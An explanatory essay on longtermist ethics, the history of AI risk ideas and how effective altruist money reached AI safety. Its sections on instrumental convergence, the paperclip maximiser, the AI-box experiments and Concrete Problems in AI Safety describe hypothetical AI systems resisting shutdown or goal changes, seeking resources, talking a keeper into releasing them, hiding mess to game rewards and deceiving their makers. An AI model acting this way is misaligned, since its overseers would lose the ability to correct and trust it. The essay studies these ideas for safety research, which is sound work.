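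On that cautious estimate, only AI safety spending is more cost-effective than the nets. Pandemic spending comes close, and asteroid detection falls far short. But the figures for AI have the least evidence behind them. Astronomers can count asteroids, whereas Greaves and MacAskill say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety and rely on expert surveys and their own judgement. People who find galactic settlement too speculative therefore still have to rely on a guess about AI.

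The argument so far concerns which option is best, and a person isn't always obliged to do what is best. Greaves and MacAskill argue that one still ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and the act violates no serious moral prohibition. They think choosing where to donate usually meets these conditions. Sending people to the guillotine for the sake of a better distant future does not, because it breaks a serious prohibition and there is almost always another way to achieve a similar good.

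### People who might never exist

One way to reject the premise that everyone counts equally is to hold that well-being matters less because it comes later. Wilkinson replies in *How to neglect the long term* that being born in 2960 rather than 1960 doesn't change the value of a person's well-being, any more than race, sex or nationality does. Even a small discount also has strange results. At 1 per cent a year, one death today would outweigh 140 deaths five hundred years from now. Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest discount would defeat their argument, but nearly all moral philosophers reject such discounting. Economists are more divided, and in a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38 per cent favoured a rate of zero.

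A more serious difficulty comes from person-affecting ethics, which holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. A person who never exists is not worse off, so extinction is terrible for those who die in it but involves no further loss. If this view is right, the absence of the 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's sum is not a loss, and Parfit was wrong about the two wars.

Bostrom considered this possibility in 2003. Sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, which he judged roughly as bad as world poverty, hunger and disease. Someone with a person-affecting view should therefore treat existential risk as very important but not overriding. He then argued that the stakes could be larger, because there might be a 1 per cent chance that some people now alive will live long enough, through advances in medicine, to enjoy a vast future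 themselves. But if they are the ones who matter, speed matters too, because they may die of old age while progress is delayed for safety. A person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh that danger against the danger of extinction, and could no longer accept a delay of 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

Greaves and MacAskill concede that the case for preventing extinction may depend on a controversial view about the value of creating people. They reply that if an AI system took over the world, or a dictator used one to impose an ideology permanently, a huge number of conscious beings could still exist afterwards, with worse lives than they might have had. Someone can value improving those lives without valuing adding people to the world. Beckstead similarly argues that people who conserve a natural resource for future generations naturally think it matters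 more if more people will need it, even if they feel no duty to make those generations larger.

A strict defender of the person-affecting view can answer that different policies also cause different individuals to be born, so nobody in the dictator's future is worse off than they would otherwise have been. But the same is true of any serious climate policy, which will change who meets whom and therefore which children are born, and hardly anyone thinks this removes the reason to spare people in 2150 from extreme heat. The AI example does save longtermism from the objection, but it replaces extinction, which everybody understands, with a more speculative event. Greaves and MacAskill also accept that the inhabitants might be almost entirely AI systems, which would then have to be conscious, or at least matter morally for some other reason, for the argument to work.

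Some arguments for preventing extinction don't depend on the number of future people. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who held that people owe some loyalty to humanity's future as a shared project that includes science, art and the search for a more just society. This position is compatible with a person-affecting view of well-being. But loyalty to a project can't be multiplied by 10¹⁶ future lives, so it supports making survival a high priority but doesn't show that survival outweighs every other cause.

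### Not knowing what will help

Most actions have effects that fade or become impossible to trace. If this were true of every action, the size of the future would be irrelevant to what anyone should do. Greaves and MacAskill reply that there are "persistent states", which the world is very unlikely to leave once it enters them. Extinction is the obvious example, since humans would almost certainly not evolve a second time. An action that changes the chance of entering such a state has an effect that doesn't fade.

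The cluelessness objection is that nobody can tell whether the distant effects of an action will be good or bad. One form of this objection is fairly harmless. Going shopping on Tuesday instead of Wednesday delays a few strangers, changes when they conceive children, and so alters who will be alive in 500 years. The change might produce a tyrant or prevent one, but a person who has no reason to expect one more than the other can treat the two possibilities as cancelling out. Greaves and MacAskill say that AI safety is different because it has an intended effect. They accept that it may fail, but think it would be too pessimistic to insist that it is as likely to do harm as good.

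Greaves and MacAskill give more attention to a second form of the objection, which concerns considerations that nobody has thought of yet. People in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future could not have known how much good science would do, and might have concluded that the best plan was to spread Christianity, by force if necessary. Longtermists today may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a sensible person can allow for "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of" and still act on the best estimate available. If that estimate is too poor, a donor can pay for research or invest the money until someone finds a better use for it.

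This shows that acting on a best guess can be rational, but not that the guess is reliable. Asteroid defence, which Greaves and MacAskill chose as an unusually solid example, shows how easily a guess can go wrong. Most of the spending they propose is for detection, but Ord and some others who worry about existential risk oppose research into deflection. A technique that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it, and miners and armies would have their own uses for it. If experts disagree about whether part of an asteroid defence would help, they can hardly be more certain about policies for technologies that don't exist yet. Saving the money does not fully avoid this problem, because someone must eventually recognise the right time to spend it.

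Greaves and MacAskill also describe assumptions under which AI safety spending would save fewer lives than the same amount spent on malaria nets. If there are only 10¹⁴ future lives, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion would remove just 0.001 per cent of that chance, AI safety spending would save 0.001 lives per $100. They consider this combination unreasonable, but say that the issue is contentious. A sceptic could also reject the case without accepting any of those figures, by arguing that the evidence is too weak to support a precise number.

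### Long shots

Suppose someone can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, a thousand times as many as the safe option, but it will almost certainly save nobody and leave the thousand to die. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that one should always take such a gamble if the prize is big enough, and many think that a theory with this implication is mistaken. The objection applies directly to Bostrom's calculation, in which a vast number makes up for a tiny probability.

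Greaves and MacAskill call this one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. To defend the argument, they cite work by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas on a series of gambles that begins with a large, guaranteed benefit. Each later gamble has a very slightly lower chance of success and a much larger prize, and the last has a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Anyone who prefers the first gamble to the last must reject at least one step between them. They must then hold that, at that step, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a barely noticeable drop in its probability, which is also hard to believe.

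In his thesis, Beckstead found that the simplest principles supporting his conclusion imply that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than a guaranteed finite one. He found no good way to avoid this implication, since rejecting it means rejecting other principles that seem obviously true. He advised people to keep using their inconsistent principles but to "use them tastefully", because nobody had found a consistent set that did better.

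A more practical reply is that the probabilities aren't so small. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and people think it reasonable to wear a helmet. If $1 billion lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000, a government that spends it has a better chance of averting disaster than the cyclist who wears a helmet. A private donor's chance is much smaller, because a gift of $10,000 would lower the risk by one in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill admit that few everyday decisions rest on so small a chance, and suggest that people's instincts about very low probabilities are unreliable. The charge of fanaticism is therefore weak against public spending but stronger against individuals who fund AI research instead of malaria nets, which is the choice effective altruists have faced.

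### Thorstad's result

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objected to the argument while granting nearly all of it. He later edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Greaves and Jacob Barrett, a collection with chapters by supporters and critics. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he accepts expected value and counts future people in full, then asks what happens if existential risk is high, as Ord believes, and stays high.

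The model, which Thorstad took from Ord, is simple. Each century that humanity survives has a value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing has any value after extinction. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up the value of all future centuries, each multiplied by the chance of surviving it, gives:

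v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk of existential catastrophe is a constant 20 per cent per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries at their present value, compared with nearly a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Those who survive gain the value of this century plus that of the future after it, v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. The benefit of the reduction is therefore:

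fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out because a higher risk gives people more to remove but shortens the future they would be saving by the same factor. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century of human life, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. Even removing all of it is worth only one century.

If the cut is measured in percentage points, the argument is even weaker for anyone who thinks the risk is high. Lowering the risk by one point is worth 0.01v/r, so it does ten times as much good when the risk is 2 per cent as when it is 20 per cent.

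Only the tenfold difference is realistic, since no risk can exceed 100 per cent, but reducing risk by one percentage point is still worth less in a more dangerous world.

Bostrom's result differs because he multiplied the cut in risk by all 10¹⁶ lives, as though people who survived the present danger would go on to survive ten million centuries. At a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, they could expect only five. This reduces the advantage of safety work but may not remove it. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000. If each century holds 10 billion lives, the five centuries contain 50 billion, and the $1 billion saves 500,000 lives in expectation. At $2,000 per life, AI safety work is twice as cost-effective as malaria nets, compared with 4,000 times on the most cautious estimate in the table.

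Thorstad tried several changes to the model that favour longtermism, but none produced a value near the astronomical figures. If the value of each century grows linearly, cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth half the present century's value. If the value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 times the present century's value. Even a project that lowered the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of it.

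### If the danger passes

One change does rescue the argument. Parfit wrote in 2011 that humanity, if it acted wisely over the next few centuries, would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period". The astronomer Carl Sagan had earlier called this period the time of perils. Suppose that the risk stays at r for n centuries, counting this one, and then drops to a much lower level s for good. A safe future is worth v(1 − s)/s, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth:

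fv[1 − (1 − r)ⁿ] + fr(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the dangerous period, which is always less than one century. The rest is the benefit from a better chance of reaching safety, which can be very large. If the danger lasts two centuries at 20 per cent and the risk then drops to 0.1 per cent, cutting today's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the risk drops to 0.01 per cent, the same cut is worth 160 centuries. But if the danger lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth a tenth of a century in either case, because people would be very unlikely to reach safety whatever anyone did now.

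Bostrom gave reasons in 2013 to expect such a drop in risk. A disaster on one planet can't kill everyone once people live on many, a civilization with mature technology has fewer dangerous discoveries left to make, and superintelligent advisers would help it foresee trouble. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra consumption.

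Thorstad finds these reasons too weak to support a large enough drop in risk. Settling Mars would protect people from an asteroid, but Ord puts all natural risks combined at only one in 10,000 per century, and a hostile superintelligence or an engineered disease could probably reach Mars too. Political unity would make governments care about more people, but some countries already have a twentieth of the world's population, so for them the number would rise at most twentyfold. Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, but the risks that worry longtermists most come from new technology. Thorstad leaves out the possibility that advanced AI will itself end the dangerous period, saying the question is too large for one paper. This is a considerable gap because Bostrom's hopes depend partly on superintelligence.

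Longtermists don't have to be confident that the danger will pass. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very low chance of lasting a billion years. If that chance is even 1 per cent and this century's risk is 20 per cent, cutting the risk by a tenth raises the chance of surviving the century from 80 to 82 per cent, and the chance of lasting a billion years from 1 to 1.025 per cent. The expected gain is about 2,500 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple model.

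The dispute therefore depends on whether a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years is a modest guess. A billion years is ten million centuries, so at a constant risk of extinction, a 1 per cent chance of lasting that long requires the risk to be about one in two million per century. On Ord's figures, the risk from natural hazards alone is about 200 times higher. Our descendants would have to make technology almost perfectly safe and learn to survive the asteroids and eruptions that nobody can yet prevent.

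## What early AI risk thinking took from the long view

Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, warned about thinking machines half a century before Bostrom estimated how many future lives were at stake. In a BBC broadcast in May 1951, Turing said that even if people could keep such machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He thought the danger would almost certainly arrive within a thousand years if it arrived at all. In another talk around the same time, he said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Scholars disagree about how serious he was, and some read these remarks as a joke at the expense of intellectuals who feared for their jobs.

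In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener began with programs that could already beat the people who wrote them at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He argued that a machine can be dangerous simply because it is faster than people, even if it is no cleverer. An off switch is useless to someone who doesn't learn in time that something has gone wrong. If a factory is programmed to make as many bottles as possible, the owner may be bankrupt before he discovers that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points and destroy the country it was defending, if the rules of the game differed from what the country wanted. Wiener wrote that people who use such machines must be sure that they have put in "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation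 of it".

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added the idea of runaway improvement. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted that machines would design better machines until they had taken over all of science, and that the result would be either a utopia or "the extermination of the human race". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control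 it.

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that later writers usually leave this sentence out. In a short autobiography written for a 1998 award ceremony, Good said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

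These concerns had reached the popular press by the 1960s. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, told *Fortune* readers that computers were reviving an ancient fear of man-made devices destroying their makers. Good's argument can be traced to the later AI risk community through Vinge (1993), whose essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quoted it at length and popularised the idea from which the Singularity Institute took its name. Wiener's influence is harder to trace. Sinick (2013), in *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, wrote on LessWrong that he was struck by the overlap with the community's own discussions, which suggests that at least some of its members had arrived at Wiener's points without reading him.

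### From speeding AI up to making it safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, its stated purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, say that it first tried to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than people, and began to work on the dangers in 2005. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dates the change earlier. It says that Yudkowsky recognised the problem of giving such machines human values between 2000 and 2003, and that most of the research changed direction as a result.

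The change appears to have been gradual rather than tied to a single date. Yudkowsky published a long paper, "Creating Friendly AI", in June 2001. In March 2002 he ran the first of his "AI box" experiments, in which he played an AI confined to a computer and tried to talk another person into releasing it. He succeeded then, and again in July 2002 and August 2005. The experiments suggest that he was already worried about AI, but the institute did not change the purpose on its tax form until 2007.

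Yudkowsky and Bostrom both belonged to transhumanist circles, whose members hoped to use technology to radically improve human bodies and minds and to live much longer. Bostrom had joined the Extropians, an online transhumanist group, in the 1990s. Gleiberman argues that transhumanists in the early 2000s sought academic respectability, partly by presenting their enthusiasm for AI and biotechnology as concern about safety. By 2002 some of them were also arguing that their goals were the best use of charitable money, measured in lives saved or improved per dollar. The wish for respectability may well have affected how they wrote, but it explains less well why Yudkowsky's institute stopped trying to quickly bring about what its founders had most hoped for.

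At least one early author came to AI risk from outside these circles. The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner discussed it in a 2004 book on catastrophes, and MIRI later described his analysis as apparently independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. The institute's last report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), confirms both dates. Campos and Schiff give 2003 and 2013, although their own citation for the book has the correct year. A small part of the more than £70 million that the technology entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford paid for the institute's first three years (Ough, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*).

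AI was not the institute's main subject at first. It had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and spent much of its early effort on the ethics of human enhancement, with funding from the European Union. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book, *Superintelligence*. Drafts circulated at a conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind also spoke. The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. *Superintelligence* became a bestseller. It covers how a superintelligent system might come about, why it would be dangerous and what people could do, as Brundage (2015) outlined in a review.

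The institute's turn to AI and the start of effective altruism therefore came within about two years of each other, in the same city and partly among the same people. According to Sandberg, effective altruists took up existential risk and the habit of thinking about humanity's place in the universe from the institute, whose researchers in turn learned to choose topics by asking where their work would make the most difference. But Bostrom had published his main papers on the long view by 2003. The early AI risk writers got the long view from him and from transhumanism, and effective altruists got it from those writers.

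### What thinking about the far future changed

Wiener treated the bankrupt bottle maker and the destroyed country as victims of the same error on different scales. Bostrom's 2013 count of future lives sets extinction apart from all other harms, and makes almost any harm from which people can recover look small. People who don't care about the year 3000 can still rank extinction as the worst outcome, since it would kill more than eight billion people who are alive today. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) discusses the California bill SB 1047, which was mainly about AI models that might cause mass casualties or severe financial damage, an ordinary standard of public safety. The long view adds the enormous gap between extinction and everything else. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, objected to that kind of ranking at the first international AI safety summit in 2023. When an abusive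 partner threatens a woman with faked explicit photographs, she asked, "is that not existential for her?"

The idea of one decisive transition also has a part that depends on the long view and a part that does not. Good's intelligence explosion requires only that machines become better than people at designing machines. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the first such system might gain enough of a lead to shape the whole future of life from Earth, so a mistake in its design could last for billions of years. Campos and Schiff report that both institutes thought a sharp acceleration likely at some point. They compare it with DeepMind's AlphaZero, which went from playing Go badly to playing far better than any world champion after a few dozen hours of training. Whether AI as a whole will improve that suddenly does not depend on the value of future people. But someone who cares mostly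 about the far future has a reason to focus on sudden change even if it is improbable, because gradual change would give later generations time to correct earlier mistakes.

Many early researchers also prioritised alignment over questions about who would own powerful AI and what they would use it for. Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an "OK outcome" supports this priority, because a future in which a few companies hold most of the wealth still counts as OK as long as people could one day change it. Wiener had the same priority for the much simpler reason that a machine with the wrong purpose harms even its owner.

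The long view doesn't consistently favour work on alignment. Greaves and MacAskill describe a dictator who uses AI to fix an ideology in place forever. That is a problem of power, and considering the distant future makes it look worse. Bostrom's 2003 "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" names two ways superintelligence could go wrong, and the first is that its builders make it serve only themselves. Writers without any longtermist theory had seen this danger too. In 1966 Cecil Maxwell (quoted by Timelines Wiki) predicted that nations would have to hand over government to "mechanical ministers" or be dominated by those that had, and that the result would be a dictatorship over the whole Earth. The preference for alignment probably came less from the long view than from the expectation of a single all-powerful machine and the interests of the mathematically minded people who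 did the work.

The long view most clearly affected what people were willing to study. Sandberg recalls that most mainstream thinkers in the 2000s saw AI as progressing slowly, but his colleagues thought the most radical possibilities were worth examining even if they were far away, because they might be existential risks. The same attitude led to some useful work on method. Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand examined claims that particle accelerators were safe, and pointed out that when an analysis gives a very small probability of disaster, the chance that the analysis is wrong may be much larger. If physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake, the possibility of a mistake is more worrying than the calculated risk. Turing took a remote danger seriously without this philosophy. In his broadcast, he was prepared to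 feel anxious about something that might be centuries away, but he didn't propose that anyone start working on it.

The long view has supported opposite conclusions about speed. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" put safety ahead of speed, but in "Ethical Issues", published the same year, he concluded that building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, would probably minimise the overall risk, since it could protect people from other dangerous technologies. Good had argued along similar lines in 1965. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, because it would give humanity "a good chance of surviving indefinitely", though he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative.

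If the future could be vast, a mistake about how fast to develop AI matters more, but the size of the future doesn't determine whether haste or delay is the mistake. That depends on which dangers are greater and whether researchers would use the extra time well. Wiener advised caution without looking beyond the next few generations. He ended his article by rejecting the "naive assumption" that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

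### Goals and intelligence

Two ideas underlie most arguments that a very capable AI system could be dangerous even if nobody meant it to be. Bostrom gave both their usual names in his 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will" and repeated them in *Superintelligence*.

The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal. The argument runs as follows:

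1. Intelligence, in the sense that matters here, is skill at finding actions that achieve a given goal.
2. Knowing which actions lead to which results doesn't settle which results to want.
3. A designer could therefore combine the same skill with very different goals.

A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and picks the one with the best score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same search will be just as good at finding ways to lose. Bostrom's own example, from 2003, was a superintelligence whose highest goal is to make paperclips. It would understand that people don't want the Earth turned into paperclip factories, but this would give it no reason to stop.

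Some philosophers reply that a truly intelligent being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom's definition avoids this dispute, because a system that can outplan every human and is indifferent to morality is dangerous whether or not it deserves to be called intelligent. Posner worried about nearly the opposite, that machines would become self-aware, reconsider the goals people had given them and refuse to take orders from a less intelligent species.

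A more practical objection is that the orthogonality thesis concerns which goals are possible, and engineers don't pick goals at random. Companies train AI systems on huge amounts of human writing and then reward them for behaving well, which may make some goals much more likely than others. It therefore doesn't follow from the thesis that a given system will have bad goals, only that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good ones.

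### Why most goals favour staying switched on

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals give a capable planner some of the same intermediate aims. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out an early version in a 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives". Suppose that a system has some goal and can plan:

1. It will usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown.
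2. It will usually achieve more if its goal stays the same, so it has a reason to resist changes to that goal.
3. Money, energy and computing power help with nearly any task, so it has a reason to acquire them.

The system needs no fear of death and no love of power for any of this.

A simple example shows why most goals would give a system reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose a system can either accept shutdown or stay on and then choose one of three other outcomes. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the four, staying on is best in three cases out of four. With 99 other outcomes, it is best in 99 cases out of 100. Staying on is better for most goals because it keeps the other outcomes available. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves a general result of this kind for environments with certain symmetries.

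Real systems may differ from the ideal planner in that proof. A program that answers one question and keeps no plan from one moment to the next gains nothing from staying on. Even a system with a reason to resist shutdown may be unable to, or may have other goals that outweigh that reason, such as obeying its operators. As with orthogonality, we can infer little about which goals training will produce from the number of goals that are possible.

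Neither idea depends on a claim about future generations. If everyone knew that humanity would die out in 2100 whatever happened, the reversed chess program would still play to lose, and the paperclip maker would still have a reason to disable its off switch. People alive before 2100 would still want to stop it, because they would prefer not to die or lose control of their lives. The only moral premise is that it would be bad if either happened to them. The far future becomes relevant later, when someone asks how much of the world's money should be spent on reducing a small chance of such an event.

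### Russell's version

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, traced the problem to how his own field defined success. Researchers had long built machines to achieve whatever objective people gave them, but people can't write down everything they care about. In a 2014 essay, Russell pointed out that a system that optimises some quantities will often push those left out of its objective to extreme values. If a farmer tells an irrigation system to produce the largest possible crop this year and doesn't mention the river, the best plan may be to drain it.

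Russell's remedy, developed in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it from them. In "The Off-Switch Game", he and three colleagues showed mathematically why this could make a machine accept shutdown. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10.

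- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits, and the owner allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

A robot that wants what its owner wants will wait for the owner's decision and leave the switch alone, provided that the robot is unsure whether its action is good and the owner is a fairly good judge. If the robot were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing by waiting. If the owner decided by tossing a coin, the robot would do better to ignore the owner and act.

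None of this refers to the far future. An owner who cares only about this afternoon has the same reason to want a working off switch. Russell's history is weaker evidence that the concern arose independently of the long view, because he gave the keynote address at a conference that the Future of Humanity Institute hosted in 2013, and the 2009 edition of his textbook had already discussed Yudkowsky's and Omohundro's work. Yet when he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended the concern in 2016, they traced it to Wiener, writing that he had stated the problem clearly in 1960 and that "we still have not solved it".

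### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In the same year, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, most of them at Google or OpenAI, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They used the example of an office-cleaning robot to explain the five problems they wanted other researchers to solve.

| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
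|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room |
| Reward hacking | Cover up a mess, if its reward depends on seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone, because it can't ask its owner about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Robustness to distributional shift | Use habits it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

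"Concrete Problems in AI Safety," by Amodei and five colleagues, argued that accidents could be discussed usefully without bringing in superintelligent machines, and that including them could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Roytburg and Miller nevertheless connect the paper's list of problems to earlier writings on AI risk. They relate side effects to Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's deceptive machines, and scalable oversight to the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence. Some of the people also overlapped, including Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper and appears in Gleiberman's list of people who were already writing about the movement's long-term causes in 2010 and 2013.

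A cleaning robot that hides dirt and a superintelligence that deceives its makers both pursue a measure of success instead of what their designers wanted. But engineers can test the robot now, so people could work on the problem as machine learning, whatever they thought about superintelligence or future generations.

Since then the field has moved further towards studying existing systems. Timelines Wiki dates the field's separation from transhumanism to between 2013 and 2022, when universities and companies set up safety teams and large donors arrived. Roytburg and Miller list three lines of research that came out of the 2016 agenda: alignment, control of systems that may not be aligned, and interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers. Former members of the Future of Humanity Institute contributed to this practical work. Jan Leike, for example, helped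 create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to guide its training. Developers came to use this method for all the major chatbots. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024, after years of disputes over administration.

Campos and Schiff note that researchers still use "alignment" and "corrigibility" (how readily a system lets people correct it), terms that MIRI and Bostrom's institute did much to spread. But the people who use these words no longer agree on what the danger is. Wang observes that a 2022 White House document on AI rights treated safety as including protection from discrimination, while SB 1047 two years later treated it as the prevention of catastrophes, so a model could meet either definition and fail the other. National security has added another meaning. The US began limiting sales of advanced chips to China mainly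 to compete with it, and Wang argues that supporters of the limits can now also present them as AI safety measures.

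## How effective altruist money reached AI safety

In 2014 the field of AI safety spent less than $2 million, according to an early count by Sebastian Farquhar, then at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Donors expect to give it about $1.85 billion in 2026. More than half of this will come from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who led the grantmaker for years, had at first decided that the field's main organisation didn't deserve a donation.

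### A formula that favours small fields

Effective altruists compare problems by scale (how big they are), tractability (how solvable) and neglectedness (how little other people are doing about them). The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, drawing on work by the Oxford mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, turned the comparison into a formula:

good done ÷ extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

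The first bracket measures scale, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. "Per cent of problem solved" and "per cent increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel and leave the good done by one more dollar. Here is an invented example with two problems, A and B, and a donor with $1 million.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by solving 1% of it | 10,000 | 2,000 |
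| Share solved by a 1% increase in resources | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Current spending per year | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Increase in resources from $1 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| Lives saved by $1 million | 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 500 | 2,000 × 0.1 × 10 = 2,000 |

Problem A is five times as big and five times as tractable as problem B, but the donor should still choose B because it has a hundredth of the funding. The advantage shrinks as other donors make the same choice. Once spending on B reaches $40 million, additional money does equal good on either problem, and at $100 million, another $1 million spent on B saves only 200 lives.

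This calculation assumes that the tractability figure stays the same as the field grows, so each doubling of resources solves the same additional share of the problem but requires twice as large an increase as the one before. Real fields can differ, because the first few researchers may achieve little until there are enough of them to check one another's work, and a problem can become easier as tools improve. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, writes in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that more capable AI models have made experiments on safety more practical, so that the field now lacks money and people more than it lacks useful lines of research.

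The formula's accuracy also depends on its inputs. In 2012 it was easy to see that few people worked on AI risk, but nobody had a good estimate of how much another researcher would achieve.

### Karnofsky changes his mind

In May 2012, while still running GiveWell, Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. His post, "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", made three main objections to the institute's ideas.

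The institute hoped to specify a goal so carefully that an extremely powerful system could pursue it safely. Karnofsky thought such a system would be very dangerous even after experts had checked the design, because a single mistake in the theory or the code might be fatal.

He also thought the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI. Google Maps is far better than a person at planning routes, but it only displays them, and the driver decides whether to follow one. Karnofsky called this a tool, as opposed to an agent, which carries out its own plans. If people built very capable tools first, they could use them to study the dangers of agents, and much of the institute's theoretical work might be unnecessary.

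His third objection was that the institute's fears depended on many specific assumptions, which were unlikely to all be true. He was also unimpressed by the organisation, which had few achievements that outsiders could check and few endorsements from experts. He did not accept that a tiny chance of saving an enormous future was reason enough to donate, because that argument would support almost any group with a dramatic enough story.

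Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, accepted many of the criticisms of how it was run and listed recent improvements. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the argument about tools. He argued that Google Maps is safe because "a short journey" is easy to define and a driver can see whether a route makes sense. He said a system that searches billions of possible plans for curing a disease needs some standard for a good plan, and must choose which few facts to show people who can't check the rest. Its designers would therefore face many of the same problems as an agent's designers. Each side was partly right about tools. The first popular chatbots were closer to tools, but companies soon turned the same models into agents because customers wanted systems that could finish a job.

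By 2016 Karnofsky was leading Open Philanthropy, which had developed from GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. That May he announced in "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity" that AI would be a major priority for the year. He was interested in "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and he thought it had at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. He argued from the three factors: the harm from misuse or accidents could be global, a funder could help by supporting researchers and drawing more people into the field, and very few donors were involved.

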